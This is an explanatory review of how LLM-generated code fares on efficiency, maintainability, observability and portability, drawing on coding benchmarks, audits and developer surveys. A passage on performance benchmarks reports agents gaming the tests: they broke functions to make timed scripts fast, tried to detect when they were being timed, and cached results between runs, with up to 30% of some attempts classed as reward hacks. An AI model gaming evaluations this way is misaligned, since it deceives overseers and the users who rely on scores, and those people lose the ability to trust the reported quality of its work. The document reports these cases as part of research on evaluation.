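# The Quality of LLM-Generated Code Beyond Correctness: Efficiency, Maintainability, Observability and Portability

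## Code quality beyond passing tests

Software engineers judge a program by whether it gives the required outputs, which they call functional correctness, and by how well it does the job. In practice, they check correctness by running the program on cases whose answers they know. Its other qualities, called non-functional, include how fast it runs, how easily a colleague can change it, what it records when something breaks and whether it works on another computer. The distinction matters for code from large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast collections of text and source code to predict what comes next, and that now write a large share of new software. Such code often passes its tests but runs slowly, is hard to change, records nothing when it fails or works on only one machine. Research on these qualities is patchy. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies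 of techniques for improving generated code and found only 70 that measured any quality besides the one the technique aimed at.

### How models write code and how benchmarks score it

An LLM writes code much as it writes prose, by continuing a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt may contain a description in English, the first line of a function or several whole files. Earlier code generators needed a detailed formal specification (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025, *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*). An LLM needs only a sentence, but it must decide whatever the sentence leaves unspecified.

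A coding agent runs such a model in a cycle that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, calls the agent loop. The agent used for the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is very simple, with the Linux command line as its model's only tool. The model writes a command, such as a search for a function's name. The surrounding program runs it and adds the output to the prompt, and the model writes the next command based on that output. This repeats until the model judges the task done and submits a patch, which is a set of changed lines. The top-ranked model averaged nearly ten minutes and about 1.1 million tokens per task.

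SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, scores patches of this kind using a procedure explained in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or request) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the human fix, but never sees the tests. Evaluators then apply its patch and run tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a proper fix, along with regression tests, which passed before and must still pass. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the share of tasks it resolves. Nothing else about a patch affects the score, unless it is so slow that it hits a time limit.

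Older benchmarks such as HumanEval test models on one function at a time and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. If *c* of *n* sampled programs pass, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Pass@k measures correctness only on what the tests check. Kadam notes that when EvalPlus gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, pass@k fell by as much as 28.9% and the ranking of models changed.

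### Four qualities and their place in ISO/IEC 25010

The common vocabulary for software quality comes from ISO/IEC 25010, first published in 2011. The current edition is ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). This edition divides quality into nine characteristics, each with subcharacteristics. One subcharacteristic is functional correctness, defined as accurate results for the intended users, which is much broader than passing a test suite.

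*Efficiency* is how much time, memory or energy the code uses for a given workload. Both editions of the standard call it performance efficiency and divide it into time behaviour, resource utilization and capacity. Capacity is the largest load a product can handle.

*Maintainability* is how easily people or agents can understand, fix and extend the code later. The standard has kept this name too, and its definition is close to everyday use, as the capability "to be modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". In a table of who each characteristic affects, maintainability is the only one of the nine that affects only maintainers. Users may never notice that a program's code is messy.

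*Portability* is how easily code runs on another machine, operating system, processor or library version. The 2011 edition lists it as a characteristic. The 2023 edition renames it flexibility and widens it to cover changes in a product's requirements and in the circumstances of its use. One subcharacteristic, adaptability, covers most of what engineers usually mean by portability, since it concerns moving a product to different hardware or software. Research still uses the old name. For example, *Validation of an analyzability model for quantum software* (2026) uses the eight characteristics of 2011, including portability.

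*Observability* is how well operators can tell from logs, metrics and traces what running code is doing and why it failed. Logs are messages that a program writes, metrics are numbers that it reports at regular intervals, such as an error rate, and a trace follows one request through the parts of a system. The term comes from control theory, as *The Kieker Observability Framework Version 2* (2025) recounts, and operations engineers adopted it for software. The standard does not list observability among its characteristics or subcharacteristics. The nearest entry is analysability, a part of maintainability that includes diagnosing the causes of failures, and a note there mentions products that analyse their own faults and report on them. An application must emit the signals itself, as OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* stresses, and operators cannot later recover information that it did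 not record, so whoever writes the code has to build observability in.

Researchers have studied these qualities very unevenly. Sun and colleagues used the standard's terms to classify 109 papers on the non-functional quality of generated code. Security accounted for 33.6%, performance efficiency for 23.3%, maintainability for 17.2% and readability for 12.9%. Neither portability nor observability had its own category, so any work on them was counted in the 6% marked "others".

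### A function that passes its test

Suppose that a project keeps customer records and someone wants a function that removes duplicates, treating two rows as the same customer if their email addresses match, and saves the result. A model might produce this:

```python
import json

def clean_email(text):
    return text.strip().lower()

def remove_duplicates(rows):
    repeats = set()
    for i in range(len(rows)):
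        for j in range(i + 1, len(rows)):
            if clean_email(rows[i]["email"]) == clean_email(rows[j]["email"]):
                repeats.add(j)
    unique = [row for i, row in enumerate(rows) if i not in repeats]
    try:
        with open("/home/dana/out/unique.json", "w") as f:
            json.dump(unique, f)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return unique
```

A test gives a deduplication function 100 rows, ten of them repeats, and checks that it returns the right 90. The function passes, so it is correct by the usual measure, but it has four faults.

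The code compares every pair of rows. With 100 rows, it compares the first with 99 others, the second with 98, and so on, which for *n* rows makes n(n−1)/2 comparisons. The alternative is to go through the rows once and check each address against a set of those already seen. This takes one lookup per row, and a lookup in a set takes roughly the same time however large the set grows.

| Rows | Pairs compared | Time at ten million comparisons a second | Set lookups |
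|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.0005 seconds | 100 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 5 seconds | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999,500,000 | 14 hours | 1,000,000 |

A function that compares every pair of rows makes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons on a million rows, where a million lookups would do. At ten million comparisons a second, a generous rate for Python, that takes about 14 hours. At 100 rows the difference is imperceptible, so a test of that size with no time limit does not detect the inefficiency.

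The last lines of the function harm observability. `except Exception: pass` makes Python ignore any error while saving. If the disk is full, or a row holds a value that the JSON file format cannot represent, the file ends up missing or cut short, and the program carries on without logging the failure. Anyone who later investigates the missing customer data has no record of the cause. The test checks only the list that the function returns, which is correct whether or not the save worked.

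The path `/home/dana/out` probably exists only on one developer's computer, so the function is not portable. A test on another machine can miss this because the function ignores the error when the save fails and still returns the correct list. Benchmarks are also poorly suited to finding such faults because their builders try to make every run identical. For its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation, Epoch AI runs each task in a bare, isolated Linux container with the needed libraries already installed and no network access. When OpenAI cleaned up the original SWE-bench, reviewers tried to remove defects that included tests whose results varied between Linux and Windows or between Python versions. Removing this variation makes sense for measuring correctness, but it also removes the conditions in which a portability fault would appear.

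The remaining fault is that the model wrote `clean_email` when the project already had a function, `normalize_email`, that does the same thing. The two behave identically at first, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. But a maintainer may later change `normalize_email` to treat addresses that differ only in a tag after a plus sign as one customer. `clean_email` would keep the old rule, and two parts of the program would identify customers differently. Engineers call this kind of duplication a code smell, a pattern that is not itself a bug but tends to make code harder to change. The standard's annex on measurement separates external properties, which engineers measure by running a product, from internal ones, which they measure by inspecting it. A stricter test could have caught the slowness, the lost error and the fixed path. To find the duplicate, someone has to read the code or run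 a static analysis tool, which checks source code without executing it.

The person who asked for this function never mentioned a million rows, error logs, other machines or existing helpers, so the result doesn't show that the model couldn't have handled them. Studies often test only whether a model can produce a quality when asked, or only whether it does so unasked. RACE and NoFunEval, two benchmarks of non-functional quality, state the requirement in the prompt. Kadam points out that they therefore measure how well a model follows instructions about quality, not what it does by default. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 performance study by Niu and colleagues, which found that a model without instructions may give a straightforward solution that is correct but inefficient.

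### Correctness scores near their ceiling

Models now score close to the maximum on the best-known tests of correctness, which weakens the argument, made for some years, that they had to get the answers right first. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that remained after experts reviewed 1,699 of the original SWE-bench problems, with three experts on each. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Vals AI leaderboard for this benchmark with 97.00%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.20%. Ten tasks separated first place from seventh. If the 500 tasks are a sample of the work one might give a model, a score of 97% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points (the square root of 0.97 × 0.03 / 500), so the order of the top three could easily be chance. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it.

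OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark earlier, on February 23, 2026, when the best score was still 80.9%. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not solve reliably, and found material faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In one case, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the human fix but not in the task, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks, presumably because they were in the model's training data.

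About 82 of the 500 problems had faults, so a model that solved only the sound ones would score about 84%. The later scores of 96% and 97% therefore mean that the best models now pass most of the faulty problems too. Some of this may come from skill at guessing the names a project's developers would have chosen, and some probably comes from memorization, but the score doesn't show how much comes from each.

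OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In eight months, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were so strict that they rejected sound patches, while others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes could pass. Human reviewers chose thin coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail that includes checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

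The best models still fail many difficult programming tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, and the bottom three scored 32% to 34%. Low scores are unsurprising because Pigott chose tasks that are difficult for current models. Besides the usual hidden tests, the grading awards partial credit and includes conditions that represent a maintainer's reasons for refusing to merge a change. Maintainers, the developers with authority to accept changes, do reject patches that pass every test. The scores therefore combine correctness with acceptability, and a total alone does not show how much of the shortfall comes from each.

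## What practitioners report

When maintainers reject a working patch, they do so for reasons that the tests didn't capture. Researchers have collected these reasons through workshops, interviews and surveys, and by reading what developers write when they repair model-generated code. These reports are good evidence of which faults take people effort to deal with, but weaker evidence of how common the faults are, because people report what annoyed them and few keep a comparable record of faults in code written by hand.

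### Research priorities and engineers' priorities

After finding that researchers had studied security most, Sun and colleagues held two online workshops to see whether engineers had the same priorities. Fifteen people from seven organisations took part, including three of the study's authors. Most of the organisations belong to Software Center, a network that links companies with universities. The participants' specialities included system integration, testing and automotive software, and their experience ranged from three years to more than 13.

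Workshop participants agreed that efficiency and security matter, but they put maintainability first and closely linked it with readability. Those in the first workshop worried most about large codebases with components 10 to 15 years old, which they thought current models do not understand well enough. One company in the second workshop had tried several sets of tools. Its engineers found small fragments of generated code generally acceptable, but larger and more complex systems were hard to read and maintain, and some repeated known vulnerabilities. The engineers responded by splitting tasks into smaller steps and using several models together.

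Sun and colleagues explain the mismatch mainly by ease of measurement. Researchers use security scanners and timers because these work on isolated pieces of code. The engineers offered no better measure of maintainability, and complained that existing ones do not reflect the effort that maintenance takes. The engineers' ranking also needs some caution. Each workshop opened with a presentation of the literature review, so participants were responding to a list they had just seen, and companies with old codebases have a special reason to fear code that is hard to change. Participants were also judging importance rather than frequency, and an engineer can reasonably put maintainability first even if slow code turns up more often. The published summary of the discussions mentions neither logging nor portability.

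Other reviews of the research show similar gaps. In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), only four of the reviewed studies measured efficiency, fewer than measured security or maintainability. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (2026) grouped the weaknesses researchers had reported in generated code by the aspect of maintainability they affect. Analysability came up 11 times and portability three times.

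Researchers have good reason to study security most. BaxBench, a benchmark of web back ends, runs real attacks against working programs, and Kadam notes that the attacks succeed on around half of each model's correct programs. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In Kadam's own tests on SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. That figure is a share of all tasks, including those the agents failed, whereas the BaxBench figure is a share of correct programs only. A few studies in the review by Sun and colleagues compared generated code with human-written code by hand and found that generated code was not uniformly worse, although its vulnerabilities differed in kind and severity.

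### Faults that developers put on record

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest list of specific faults from real projects, with 87 types. The researchers first searched commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, made on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2022 and October 2025. They looked for messages in which a developer described fixing a problem and blamed an AI tool for it, such as "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot". They read the 914 commits they found and discarded duplicates, dead links and false matches, including cases where the tool had found the bug rather than caused it. The remaining 230 commits yielded 51 types of fault.

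Next they read 299 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub and in which ChatGPT used phrases typical of an apology. They could see the mistake in the code in 453 exchanges, which added 25 types. Finally, they interviewed 17 practitioners and three researchers, recruited through personal contacts. The interviews averaged 45 minutes and added the last 11 types.

Most of the recorded faults concern incorrect code. Functional errors make up 38.8%, and about a quarter are build and static errors, such as broken syntax or calls to functions that do not exist. Maintainability and readability account for 11.8%, configuration and infrastructure for 6.1%, performance for 4.2%, testing for 4.0% and documentation for 3.6%. The eighth category covers user interfaces. Much of this evidence comes from older models, so the share of code that fails to build is probably lower today.

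Of the 87 types, 50 appear in none of five earlier taxonomies built from benchmark solutions. One of these is a made-up value that the model could not have worked out from its context. For example, Copilot updated a script to download a newer version of the OpenSSL library but changed the checksum that verifies the download to an invalid one, so the script would have fetched the right file and then rejected it.

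This taxonomy comes closest to a single list of all four weaknesses, though it gives them very unequal places.

| Quality | Place in the taxonomy | Share of instances | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | Main category, together with readability | 11.8% | 95% |
| Efficiency | Main category, called performance | 4.2% | 65% |
| Portability | No category; nearest is dependencies and compatibility, under configuration | About 2% | Not given |
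| Observability | Logging, a small subcategory of maintainability | A few instances | Not given |

Most of the maintainability complaints were about structure. Half of the interviewees named duplicated code as a persistent problem, and in one conversation a developer objected that ChatGPT had rebuilt a component instead of reusing the project's existing one. A VentureBeat writer describes the same habit in agents, which may follow an instruction literally and add near-repetitive logic without moving the common part into a shared function. Asking for a clean-up does not always help. In one conversation that Tufano and colleagues read, the model shortened a function's overlong parameter list but made a function too long in the process.

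The performance faults were mostly unnecessary computation or data. In one case the model configured Tailwind CSS, a tool that generates style sheets, to scan the whole project instead of only the web pages. The interviewers asked directly about performance, which may have raised the 65% figure for interviews. In the other two sources, where nobody prompted the developers, performance came up 14 times in 230 commits but only seven times in 453 exchanges. Slowness is probably easier to notice once code is in a project and handling real data. Badly chosen algorithms were more common in the exchanges, with 54 cases compared with seven in the commits, presumably because developers seldom commit code with a visibly wrong basic approach.

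The 17 reports about dependencies and compatibility include missing libraries and incompatible versions. In one conversation about Go, the model repeatedly forgot or mishandled the file that declares a program's outside libraries. The true number of portability faults may be higher, because the researchers classified 31 instances of wrong paths and missing file references as build errors. The path `/home/dana/out` in the customer-records function would probably count as one of these.

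Logging hardly appears in these reports, which may be partly due to how developers handle it. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) found that people mostly repair an agent's logging in later commits and seldom ask for changes during review. A search like the one by Tufano and colleagues misses these commits unless the developer blames the AI in the commit message. A missing log message also does no visible harm until something fails and an engineer needs it.

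The shares therefore do not measure how often models make mistakes. The sample misses developers who fix generated code without mentioning it and those who never discover the fault. Tufano and colleagues tested two of their own filters. Of 30 conversations that they had excluded for length but that contained an apology, 21 included a relevant fault. Of 30 conversations of normal length without an apology, only two did. How often faults appear thus depends heavily on which conversations are chosen. But none of the 60 conversations contained a new type of fault, so the list of types is more reliable than the percentages.

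### Surveys of developers and managers

Surveys reach far more people than interviews, but their questions are less precise. More than 49,000 developers answered Stack Overflow's 2025 survey (*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025). According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. The most common frustration, which 66% selected, was solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging generated code takes more time. These answers mostly concern correctness. Coding models have also improved a great deal since the survey.

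Sonar's more recent *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* suggests that AI writes 65% of committed code and that 76% of developers cannot verify it fast enough. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if the second figure is high. If the figure is roughly right, though, many developers have little time to look for faults that tests miss, so a lack of complaints about portability, for example, is weak evidence that the code is portable.

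New Relic, which sells monitoring software, addresses observability directly. In its *2026 AI Code Report* (2026), respondents rate AI-generated code higher in review, but it leads to worse outcomes in production. Integration failures, compliance issues, data integrity problems and security vulnerabilities had each affected roughly three in ten organisations in the previous six months. The company calls the gap between review and production a "strategic opening for the observability category", which is a sales argument as well as a finding. The respondents also did not work closely with the code. New Relic's *State of AI Coding 2026* describes them as technology decision-makers at manager level and above.

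Even if the reports of production failures are accurate, they do not show that generated code is worse than human code. Suppose that AI writes two-thirds of a company's new code and that AI and human code fail equally often per line. Two-thirds of the failures in new code would then come from AI, and managers would see many more AI failures than they did a few years ago. To separate quality from volume, a survey would need to measure failures per change for each kind of code.

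The accounts of clean-up work are more informative because they concern the respondents' own time. In Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, site reliability and DevOps engineers, who keep software running, report losing up to a third of their week to sorting out and restructuring generated code that reached production unchecked. Many technology leaders now tell the AI to build logs and traces into the code it writes. This suggests they don't expect adequate logging otherwise, though their answers don't show how well the models follow the instruction.

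### Developers who report good results

All 20 people whom Tufano and colleagues interviewed said that AI tools save time and considerably reduce manual coding. Three used them to explore ideas and architectures, understand unfamiliar code or choose technologies, and five said that the tools make it easier to learn something new. However, sixteen of them had at some point abandoned a generated solution because they could not make it work, and nine mentioned the constant need to review and debug, which sometimes used up much of the time saved.

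All 20 interviewees admitted that some of the faults came from mistakes in their own prompts. Eight thought that many faults resemble those that human developers make, and three compared them to the work of junior, but not senior, colleagues. Almost all had also met bugs that they considered specific to AI. Blincoe, a University of Auckland researcher quoted by LeadDev, puts more weight on the models' limits, and argues that generated code is not optimised for qualities such as maintainability and efficiency and that models often lack the context of the existing codebase.

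One company in Sun and colleagues' workshops was giving a model both formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do, and ordinary documentation. Its engineers got unexpectedly good results from simple prompts without worked examples. Workshop participants also suggested that people may expect more of generated code than of their colleagues' code. If so, some complaints reflect a stricter standard rather than worse code. More interviews could not distinguish the two, because the interviewees would apply the same standard.

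Takerngsaksiri, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2025), in *Code Readability in the Age of Large Language Models*, surveyed practitioners at the software company Atlassian about whether readability still matters when models write the code. Atlassian's *Why Code Readability Still Matters in the Age of LLM Agents* reports that most developers believed it does. The company also used the same measures to compare code from its own agent, RovoDev, with human-written code. The differences were negligible in Java, Kotlin, Go and Scala. In TypeScript and Python the agent's code was slightly longer and a little less maintainable, but Atlassian found no significant difference in complexity or comment quality. Atlassian has a product to promote, and these measures cover only part of what its developers mean by readable code. Even so, the differences are much smaller than the complaints about duplication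 and structure would suggest.

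## Timed tests of efficiency

Timing code can reveal slowness that developers don't notice or report. Researchers have run two kinds of timed experiment. Some give a model an ordinary programming problem without mentioning speed, then time the code it writes to learn what models do by default. Others give an agent a working project with a slow workload and ask it to make the workload faster, to learn what models can do when asked.

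### Code written with no word about speed

A useful timed test needs much larger inputs than the 100 rows in the customer-records test, and another program to compare against. Three benchmarks published in 2024 addressed these needs in different ways.

Huang and colleagues built EffiBench from 1,000 problems on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and paired each problem with one of the site's fastest human solutions. GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long to run as the human solutions on average, and almost 14 times as long in the worst case. Most programmers would also write slower code than the fastest entries on a public site, so the figure overstates the gap between GPT-4 and an ordinary developer.

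Mercury, by Du and colleagues, has 1,889 Python tasks and compares the running time of a model's program for each task with those of a range of human solutions. Its percentile-weighted score, Beyond, gives an incorrect program zero and a correct one a weight of (S − t)/(S − F), where S is the slowest human time, F the fastest and t the model's time. Times outside the human range count as S or F, so the weight is always between 0 and 1. If human solutions take between 40 and 140 milliseconds and the model's takes 65, the weight is 75/100, or 0.75. A model that solves 70% of the tasks, each with this weight, has a Beyond score of 52.5%. Leading models of the time passed 65% of the tasks but scored under 50% on Beyond, so their correct programs had an average weight below about 0.77.

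For EvalPerf, Liu and colleagues chose tasks where the choice of method affects speed and generated inputs that take a lot of computation. They compared each program with reference solutions at several distinct levels of speed and scored it by the level it matched, so a difference of a few milliseconds counted for little. Larger models did not reliably write faster code.

These results are for models that are now at least two years old. EffiBench-X, a 2025 successor covering six languages, measured the best model at about 62% of human efficiency. That figure and GPT-4's are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which can run and time their code before submitting it. In the older benchmarks, the model writes one function and never runs it, so these benchmarks cannot show whether an agent would check its code's speed without being told to.

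### Kinds of waste in generated Python

Timing a program does not show why it is slow. For *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025), two researchers read and labelled 492 short Python programs by CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma. These small open models, each with fewer than eight billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), had each attempted the 164 tasks of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. GPT-4o-mini first assessed every program, and the researchers checked and extended its assessments.

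The researchers use "inefficiency" for almost any defect, including missing imports and wrong logic, which affected 68.5% of the programs. Their performance category covers wasted time and memory, which affected 34.15% of the programs. A program could have more than one kind of waste.

| Kind of waste | Share of programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More memory than the task needs | 18.7% | Storing a full list of results when the program uses them one at a time |
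| An algorithm whose cost grows too fast | 18.5% | Using insertion sort on a long list, where quicksort usually needs far fewer steps |
| Repeated steps | 5.28% | Computing a value again instead of keeping it in a variable |
| Steps with no effect on the result | 2.44% | Converting a value to another type for no reason |
| Loops that stop too late | 2.44% | Searching a sorted list beyond the point where the value could be |
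| Loops that cover too wide a range | 0.61% | Testing whether *n* is prime with every divisor up to *n* instead of up to √*n* |

For a prime number near one million, the last mistake means trying about a million divisors instead of a thousand, while an unnecessary type conversion may add almost no running time. The researchers found the waste by reading the code, so the shares measure how often each kind occurs, not how much time it takes.

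Wrong programs also affect these figures. CodeLlama had the fewest logic faults of the three models but the most performance faults, in 48.78% of its programs. CodeGemma produced no meaningful solution in 57.93% of its attempts, and a function that does nothing has no performance faults to count. The share of working programs with performance faults was therefore probably higher than 34%. These three small models are a poor guide to how often much stronger models make the same mistakes.

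The researchers also surveyed 58 people who use LLMs for coding, most of them academics. Respondents rated the importance of performance faults at 3.52 out of 5, compared with 4.03 for logic faults. Several said that they do not expect highly optimised code from a model and that they speed it up by hand when they need to.

### Speeding up real projects on request

In a real project, the slow step may be several files away from the function that a user calls, and single-function benchmarks leave out the work of finding it. Three newer benchmarks therefore draw on the histories of open-source projects. In each task, an agent starts with the code as it was before a developer made it faster and tries to speed it up. Evaluators check that the agent's patch breaks no tests and compare the resulting speed with that of the developer's version.

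Epoch AI's *GSO* reproduces the prompt for one of these benchmarks. The agent gets a script and must make it run faster without changing the project's behaviour or tuning the code to the script's particular inputs. The prompt tells it to time the script, edit the code and time the script again.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks from ten projects and counts an attempt as a success if the patch is correct and achieves at least 95% of the speedup from the human solution. Claude 4, the best model tested, succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks. With ten tries per task, about 15% of the tasks had at least one success. When the researchers gave o4-mini a description of the human solution and the files to change, it still succeeded only 5.7% of the time on its first attempt, so finding the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

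*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 140 pull requests, or proposed code changes, chosen from more than 100,000. Each one measurably sped up its project's own unit tests, which check individual parts of a program. The score counts only as much improvement as the timings can support. The researchers time each test 20 times before the patch and 20 times after it. They then reduce the original times by 1%, 2% and so on, until a statistical test no longer finds the patched version faster. The score is the last reduction that passes, so a patch that cuts a test from about ten seconds to eight would score somewhat under 20%. The developers' patches averaged 10.85%. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, averaged 2.26%.

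Unit tests are poor tests of speed because developers deliberately keep them short. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a separate slow script for each of its 498 tasks and uses the projects' own tests only to check correctness. The scripts took nearly 200 hours to write, according to Ma and Reddi (2026), in *SWE-fficiency*. The tasks come from nine Python projects, including the numerical library NumPy and the table-handling library pandas. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 15 models, with 0.225 on a scale where the human expert scores 1.

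### The speedup ratio and the harmonic mean

Speedup is the running time before a patch divided by the running time after it. The speedup ratio is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, which equals the running time of the expert's version divided by that of the agent's. For example, if the expert's patch cuts a workload from 60 seconds to 12 and the agent's cuts it to 50, the speedups are 5 and 1.2, and the ratio is 12/50, or 0.24. A ratio above 1 means the agent's version is faster than the expert's. If the agent's patch fails the tests, evaluators treat the code as unchanged, which makes the ratio 1 divided by the expert's speedup. The ratio cannot fall below 0.001.

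In one pandas task, the expert made a comparison 20.5 times faster by avoiding a conversion to a slow data type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut that applies only when no values are missing, which made the comparison 2.3 times faster, for a speedup ratio of 0.11.

Ma and colleagues average the ratios with the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If an agent ties with the expert on one task and gets 0.11 on another, the harmonic mean is 2/(1 + 9.09), or 0.198, while the ordinary average would be 0.555. The harmonic mean is a good choice because it compares total running times when the expert's version of every workload takes equally long. If each workload takes the expert's code one second, the expert's total is 2 seconds and the agent's is 10.09 seconds, and 2/10.09 is again 0.198. One very slow workload can dominate the agent's total and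 therefore the score.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.225 even though it beat the expert on 43% of the tasks. On another 47% it sped up the code, but by less than the expert did. Its patches failed the tests on 9% of the tasks and made the code slower on 1%. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of the tasks but scored 0.148. A few large shortfalls can lower the score sharply, so 0.225 does not mean that a typical patch achieves less than a quarter of the expert's speedup. For example, an agent that tied with the expert on 99 tasks and failed the tests on one where the expert had gained a hundredfold would score 100/(99 + 100), or 0.50.

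### Where agents fell short

The most damaging mistake on SWE-fficiency was working on the wrong part of the program. Ma and colleagues divided each expert's gain among the functions the expert had edited, and found that more than 68% of the gain lay in functions the model never touched, even though models chose the same files as the expert more than 55% of the time. On GSO's website, Shetty, Jain and colleagues describe agents that tried to speed up Python code with parallel threads, although Python normally lets only one thread run at a time. A profiler gives more direct evidence of where the time goes by measuring how long each function takes. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes an agent that uses one to refine its patches.

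Agents also stopped too soon. Among SWE-fficiency runs that fell short of the expert, the median ended after 30 to 50 actions, although the limit was 100. Ma and colleagues call this satisficing, which means accepting the first measurable speedup instead of looking for a larger one. On GSO, three-quarters of runs ended before 100 steps, although the limit was at least 200.

Many of the speedups that agents found came from shortcuts, such as storing earlier results or adding a quick exit for one kind of input, while the experts restructured the code to process every element faster. In a GSO task on Pillow, a Python image library, o4-mini only changed two compiler settings, which achieved nothing because Pillow's normal build was already optimised. The developer had rewritten the slow routine with special processor instructions. Agents did much worse on GSO tasks that required changes outside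 Python.

Some patches made the timed script fast by breaking the software. One replaced a pandas operation that should transform a table with code that returned the table unchanged. Others changed a basic NumPy function for every program that uses it. Agents also tried to detect when they were being timed, or to save results between timing runs, and Ma and colleagues had to add checks against both. On GSO, Shetty and Jain (2025) classified up to 30% of a model's attempts as reward hacks, meaning attempts to game the benchmark. The correctness tests had caught none of these. The GSO leaderboard now includes a second score that penalises reward hacks.

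The same experiments produced some excellent patches. GPT-5 mini, which ranked near the bottom on SWE-fficiency, made one pandas conversion 1.98 times faster, compared with 1.38 times for the expert's patch. On GSO, o4-mini made Pillow's code for counting the frames in a TIFF image about 4.2 times faster. The original code loaded each frame in turn, while the new version followed the file's pointers from one frame to the next without decoding anything, and its running time grew linearly with the number of frames instead of quadratically.

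### Newer scores and the July 2026 audit

GSO scores rose quickly after a poor start in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25% (GSO, 2025). Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%, and both models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* lists MiniMax M3 at 0.348 as of June 2026, well above the earlier best of 0.225. However, the SWE-fficiency score is a harmonic mean, so a model can gain that much by avoiding a few very low ratios.

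In July 2026, Chen, Sun and colleagues audited GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* They first ran all 740 of the developers' own patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, and checked whether each patch still met the rule its benchmark had used to accept it. The patches met it in all 12 runs for 411 of the 498 SWE-fficiency tasks, 39 of the 102 GSO tasks and 11 of the 140 SWE-Perf tasks.

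SWE-Perf did badly because the developers' patches in it barely change the running time. The median change was 0.03%, while repeated timings of the same task typically varied by 1.41 percentage points. On GSO and SWE-fficiency, the median patch cut the running time by more than half, so variation of a few points rarely matters. GSO lost many tasks because its rule requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on its tests, but in 91 of its 102 tasks the developer's patch still beat the original code in every run. The gap between 10.85% and 2.26% on SWE-Perf therefore deserves little weight, while most SWE-fficiency tasks provide a sound comparison.

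Chen and colleagues then examined how scores depend on how benchmarks combine results. GPT-5 ranked seventh of eight models on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. The ten worst of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum that determines a model's harmonic mean. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounted for a third of that sum. Using the median ratio gives very different results.

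| Model | Harmonic mean | Median ratio | Tasks where it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 1.006 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 1.004 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 0.993 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.986 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.950 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 | 0.919 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 0.858 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.497 | 8% |

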